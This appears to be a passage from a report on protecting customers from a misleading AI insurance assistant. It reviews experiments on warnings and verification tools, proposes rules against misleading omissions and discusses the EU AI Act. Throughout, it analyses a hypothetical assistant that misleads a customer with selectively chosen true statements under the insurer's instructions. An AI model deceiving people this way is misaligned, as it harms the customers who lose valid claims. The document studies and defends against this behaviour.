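Most customers will not think to ask the insurer for the assessor's report, so their protection depends on choices others make beforehand. The developer trains the model, the insurer writes its instructions and designs the chat window, and legislators limit how the insurer may use it. Any of them could make customers harder to mislead, but some of their options would also make customers ignore good advice.

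### A test for safeguards

A safeguard should reduce belief in false claims more than it reduces belief in true ones. An experiment in which the AI system argues only for falsehoods cannot test this, because users who distrust everything the system says would do as well as users who can tell its true claims from its false ones.

Suppose customers rate five true and five false statements about their policy, as in the earlier example of discernment, and the assistant argues equally persuasively for all ten.

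| | Average belief in true statements | Average belief in false statements | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After the chat, no safeguard | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| After the chat, with a warning that halves persuasion | 66 | 46 | 20 |
| After the chat, with a safeguard that works mainly on falsehoods | 72 | 42 | 30 |

The warning halved the assistant's influence, but customers who read it were no better at telling true statements from false ones. An evaluator who looked only at the false statements would miss this and call the warning a success.

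The warning can even make them worse at it. Let *D* be discernment before the chat, and let *T* and *F* be the number of points by which the assistant raises belief in true and false statements. If a warning leaves the same share *r* of both effects, discernment after the chat is

*D* + *r*(*T* − *F*).

A warning that lowers *r* improves discernment if the assistant is better at promoting falsehoods than truths, and reduces it if the assistant is better at promoting truths. The truthful version of GPT-4o that Costello and colleagues tested was about 6.4 points better at promoting truths than falsehoods, so a warning that halved both effects would have reduced people's discernment by about 3.2 points.

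The value of a warning also depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 95 of them correct, and customers accept 80% of its answers whether or not they are right. They then believe 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A warning that halved acceptance would stop them from believing 2 wrong answers and 38 right ones, which is worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much damage as missing a right one. If about half of the assistant's answers about expensive claims were wrong, the same warning on those answers would make customers miss only one right answer for each wrong one they avoided. The insurer would therefore do better to show a warning with those questions than on every screen.

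### Warning people about persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way". A control group saw no warning.

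In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the participant's starting view. In the second experiment, one group also learned which answer the researchers had instructed the model to argue for.

Across both experiments, the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with a margin of error from about 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points out of 100, and the more specific one by 3.5. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

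Naming the model's instructions added surprisingly little, given that knowing the assistant's selection rule was decisive in the two-fact example. Participants in a political argument can tell which side the model is on after a reply or two, so they may have learned nothing new from the extra sentence. The insurer's customer, however, might not realise that the assistant is arguing for anything. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the margin of error for each warning was more than 3 points either way.

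The figure of one-half is less certain than its margin suggests. The warnings reduced persuasion by 2.06 points on average, while people without a warning moved by 8.42 points, which would suggest a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter is not a better estimate than a half. Some of the 8.42 points may also not have been persuasion, because people who start with an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the raw figures imply.

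Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in participants' general trust in generative AI, which they take as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. This is encouraging, but people whose general trust is unchanged could still discount a true argument that comes with a warning. The experiments could not show whether participants did this, because most of the topics were questions of political attitude with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

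### Doubts about a chatbot that was right

A similar message can also stop people learning from an accurate chatbot. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government budget works like a household's. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the consensus view among academic economists.

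Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that the model had some bias and that AI companies try to correct it. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. For one of these two groups, the researchers strengthened the message with a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside a politician from that party.

Without any message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan message and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the messages cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger message.

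People who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued back more than the control group. They were defending a mistake against accurate information, but an evaluator looking for critical engagement might have counted the increase as a benefit.

Both partisan messages did significantly more damage than the message about bias in general, so the wording of a warning may matter a great deal. An insurer's one-sentence explanation of how its assistant works would probably provoke less resistance than a claim that the assistant is on a rival political side.

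The two sets of experiments used different messages, subjects and scales, and only DiGiuseppe and Robison had a right answer to measure against, so subtracting 28% from 48% does not show that warnings improve discernment by 20 points. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear a true or a false claim, with or without the same warning. If the warning cut persuasion from 12 points to 6 for false claims and from 12 to 9 for true ones, discernment would rise by 3 points, but people would learn a quarter less from true claims.

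### A button for checking the answer

Verification tools might work better than warnings because a check can give different results for true and false claims. *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment by Liao and Sundar in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested these tools on 477 people with a chatbot that gave false information. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was and what kind of verification it offered, across eight groups of about 60 people.

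According to the Penn State University news report *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and each sent it one prompt from a list. One of the false replies claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated the chatbot's credibility. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* says the more conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies gradually.

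People trusted the chatty version more, even though its information was just as false. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty style makes people less likely to apply what they call the negative machine heuristic, the common assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments.

The verification tool took one of three forms, and a fourth set of participants had none.

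| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| A small icon warning that the information might be wrong | Not enough to reduce trust |
| A button that participants had to click before continuing | Less trust after clicking |
| A button that participants could choose to click | Less trust among those who clicked, which was nearly half |

The result for the optional button is hard to interpret because people who already doubted the chatbot were probably more likely to click it. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers assigned it at random. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) interprets the experiment as showing lower trust and credibility in the groups with a button. It also notes that the researchers measured only immediate effects, so the experiment does not show whether people became better at judging later answers on their own.

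All the information was false, so a fall in trust was always the right response. The experiment therefore shows that checking can make people more sceptical, but not that it makes them better at telling true answers from false ones. Adding a group that received accurate answers would show whether it does. If the button works as it should, people in that group who click it will believe the answers at least as firmly as before.

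A verification button could even backfire for the customer with the ruined floor. The assistant has told her, truthfully, that her policy excludes slow leaks. A button that searched public sources and the policy would confirm this, and she might take the confirmation as proof that her claim will fail. To help her, the button would have to check the conclusion she is likely to draw, which requires access to the claims file.

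Making the check compulsory would reach the half of users who don't click, but it would also delay customers with simple questions, such as when the insurer is open. The insurer could require it only before a customer abandons a claim. Even then, people may learn to click without reading, so an evaluator should record what they remember of the result as well as whether they clicked.

### Source links and the claims file

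Many chatbots already attach links to their answers, but few users follow them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often participants hovered over or clicked on references in several systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers and often agreed with them without looking at a reference, even in systems whose references were less accurate.

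Getting users to open more of the linked sources would help them catch invented quotations and misread sources. It would do little against selective disclosure, because the assistant chooses the links as well as the facts. Suppose its answer links to the slow-leak exclusion in the policy and to the assessor's remark about old stains. The customer opens both and finds that the assistant reported them accurately. But the passage that matters is in a part of the file that the answer doesn't link to, and she can't tell from the screen that it exists.

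She might find the missing fact by chance if the second link opened the assessor's whole report instead of a short extract. Designers can therefore help by choosing to have links open more of a document, but only when the missing fact happens to be near one that the assistant mentions.

A list of every document in the file would help more, because the customer could then draw conclusions from what the answer left out, as diners do when a restaurant doesn't display its hygiene grade. If the list included "assessor's report, 14 pages" but the answer didn't mention the report's conclusion, she could ask why. This would probably solve only part of the problem, since receivers in Farina and colleagues' study were too trusting even when they knew how much evidence the sender had.

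Access to the file is the only interface measure that lets her find the omission without the assistant's cooperation, but it also requires the most of her. If customers opened a link to the file as rarely as ChatGPT's users clicked on references, most would never see the assessor's note, and those who opened the file would have 200 pages to read. She could give the file to a broker or another model, but that takes time, and she would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

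The insurer could remove most of this work by showing the assessor's conclusion, word for word, beside any answer about whether a claim is covered. Software could copy the passage from a fixed field in the report, so the assistant would not choose it. The customer would see the conclusion without having to be suspicious, click anything or know how to read insurance files. No experiment has measured how well this would work, and it suits only decisions where someone can say in advance which document matters most. An insurer that wanted to discourage claims would have no reason to adopt it.

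### Rules on what the model may leave out

Developers can train a model to follow certain rules regardless of what a business tells it to do. A rule against saying anything false would not be enough, because a model told to be truthful could still mislead people in the conspiracy experiments.

A rule that covers the kitchen case has to address the impression an answer leaves. The model should not use true statements to suggest something it has good evidence against. Any short answer omits most of a long file, so the rule also has to limit which omissions count. A workable test is whether the missing fact would probably change the user's decision. The assessor's conclusion easily meets that test, unlike the name of the plumber who fixed the pipe.

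Businesses sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, for example if the file contains a neighbour's personal details or notes from a fraud investigation. The model can do this without misleading the customer if it tells her that it is withholding something. "I can't discuss the assessor's report here, but you can request a copy" gives her no new facts about the pipe, but it avoids creating a false belief and tells her how to find out more. If the model instead talks only about slow leaks and old stains, it withholds the same information but deceives her.

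The same distinction applies to hidden instructions. An insurer may not want to publish its assistant's full instructions, and most customers would not read them. Customers would benefit more from one plain sentence saying that the assistant works for the insurer and has instructions about how to discuss claims. The warning experiments suggest that such a sentence could reduce persuasion, but it needs the same test for discernment because it would also accompany accurate answers. A stricter rule would forbid some instructions outright, such as one to discourage valid claims, so that there would be no harmful instructions to disclose.

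To test whether a model follows such rules, an evaluator needs to know what it left out. She could prepare 100 invented claims files, each with one passage that settles the claim in the customer's favour, and run each file twice. The model would have neutral instructions in one run and, in the other, instructions from the insurer to keep payouts low, with no mention of deception. Suppose the model mentions the decisive passage in 90 of the neutral runs and 40 of the others. The insurer's instructions would then have suppressed it in 50 of the 100 cases, even if every sentence the model wrote was true. The model's 10 omissions in the neutral runs show how often it overlooks something important.

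The evaluator should also plant passages that count against the customer. A model that learned to mention only good news would do well on the first set of files but mislead people whose claims were bound to fail. Human readers would then need to say whether they think each policy pays, because a model could mention the decisive passage in a subordinate clause near the end and still leave most readers with the wrong impression.

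### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act already bans some forms of deception by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies to both putting such a system on the market and using it, so it could reach both the developer and the insurer. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

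Deception alone does not break this rule. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. The ban would not cover a customer who was misled about her policy but claimed anyway, because her behaviour did not change. A customer who gave up a valid claim for a ruined kitchen floor has a better case, though someone would still have to decide whether the cost of a floor is significant harm. The loss of a small claim probably would not qualify, even if the insurer saved a large sum by misleading thousands of customers in the same way.

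Whether paltering counts as deceptive depends on how courts and regulators read the term. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The word "misleading" would be unnecessary if only false statements counted, so true statements chosen to create a false impression probably fall within the description. This reading also fits the ban's purpose, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies as protecting people's ability to decide for themselves. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Bundesnetzagentur stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

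Among the other routes to a false belief, lies and honest errors are easier to classify. An insurer that instructed its assistant to lie about coverage would be using a deceptive technique on any reading. An assistant that honestly misread the exclusion would be hard to describe as using a technique at all. Silence is less clear, because an assistant that merely fails to correct the customer's mistake about old pipes has presented no information on the point, false or misleading. A regulator could argue that the whole conversation was misleading, but that argument would be less certain to succeed than one about paltering.

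Proof may be a greater obstacle than interpretation. To show that the assistant misled the customer with true statements, someone has to compare its answers with the claims file and the insurer's instructions. The customer has neither, and she may not even suspect that she has reason to complain. Enforcement would therefore depend on a regulator that inspects files, an employee who reports the practice, or records that happen to reach the customer.

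Article 50's transparency rule for chatbots is that people should know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Other parts of the article cover the labelling of certain AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The insurer could comply by calling the service an "AI assistant" at the top of the chat window. The customer would then know that she was talking to a machine, but she would still be vulnerable because she would not know what it had read or what the insurer had told it to do.

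The EU amended the Act in July 2026, chiefly to postpone some deadlines and simplify its application. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and adds two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show that the bans cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they give no new protection to a customer who receives misleading advice. The recitals also state that Article 5 remains under review, so more bans are possible.

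The amendments also affect who would investigate the insurer. The recitals give the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems that a company or corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. Other businesses that use such a system remain under national supervision. An insurer that bought its assistant from a large AI company would therefore normally answer to a national authority, while the AI Office might supervise the supplier. If the insurer's instructions caused the deception, the national authority would need to see them.

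### Safeguards for the insurance assistant

The insurer's assistant has several advantages over the customer, and a measure that reduces one may not affect the others. For example, a customer who knows about the insurer's instructions still cannot see the assessor's note, and even if she has the note, the assistant can still agree with whatever she already suspects. The table gives the most promising measure for each advantage. Measures whose evidence comes from a different kind of task still need to be tried with real insurance questions, and the trial should count how many true claims they make people reject.

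| What gives the assistant its advantage | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining gap in the kitchen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has read the claims file | Show the assessor's conclusion beside the answer, list all the documents and let the customer share the file with a second adviser | Debates helped judges most when the advisers had a text that the judges could not read | The insurer controls the file, and nobody has tested the display of a fixed passage |
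| It knows more about insurance | A check against independent sources before she gives up a claim | In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people who used a verification button trusted false health information less | Nearly half used the button when they had a choice, and it could confirm a true but misleading statement |
| It has a hidden goal | A ban on instructions to discourage valid claims, and a plain statement that the assistant works for the insurer | Warnings cut political persuasion by about half in Orchinik and Rand's experiments | Similar doubts made people learn less from a truthful chatbot, and only an inspection would show whether the insurer obeyed the ban |
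| It knows what she already suspects | Select the relevant passages from the file before the model sees her opinion | In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, random examples led about five times as many people to the rule as the default chatbot did | The puzzle was abstract, and the model could still slant its explanation of the passages towards her view |
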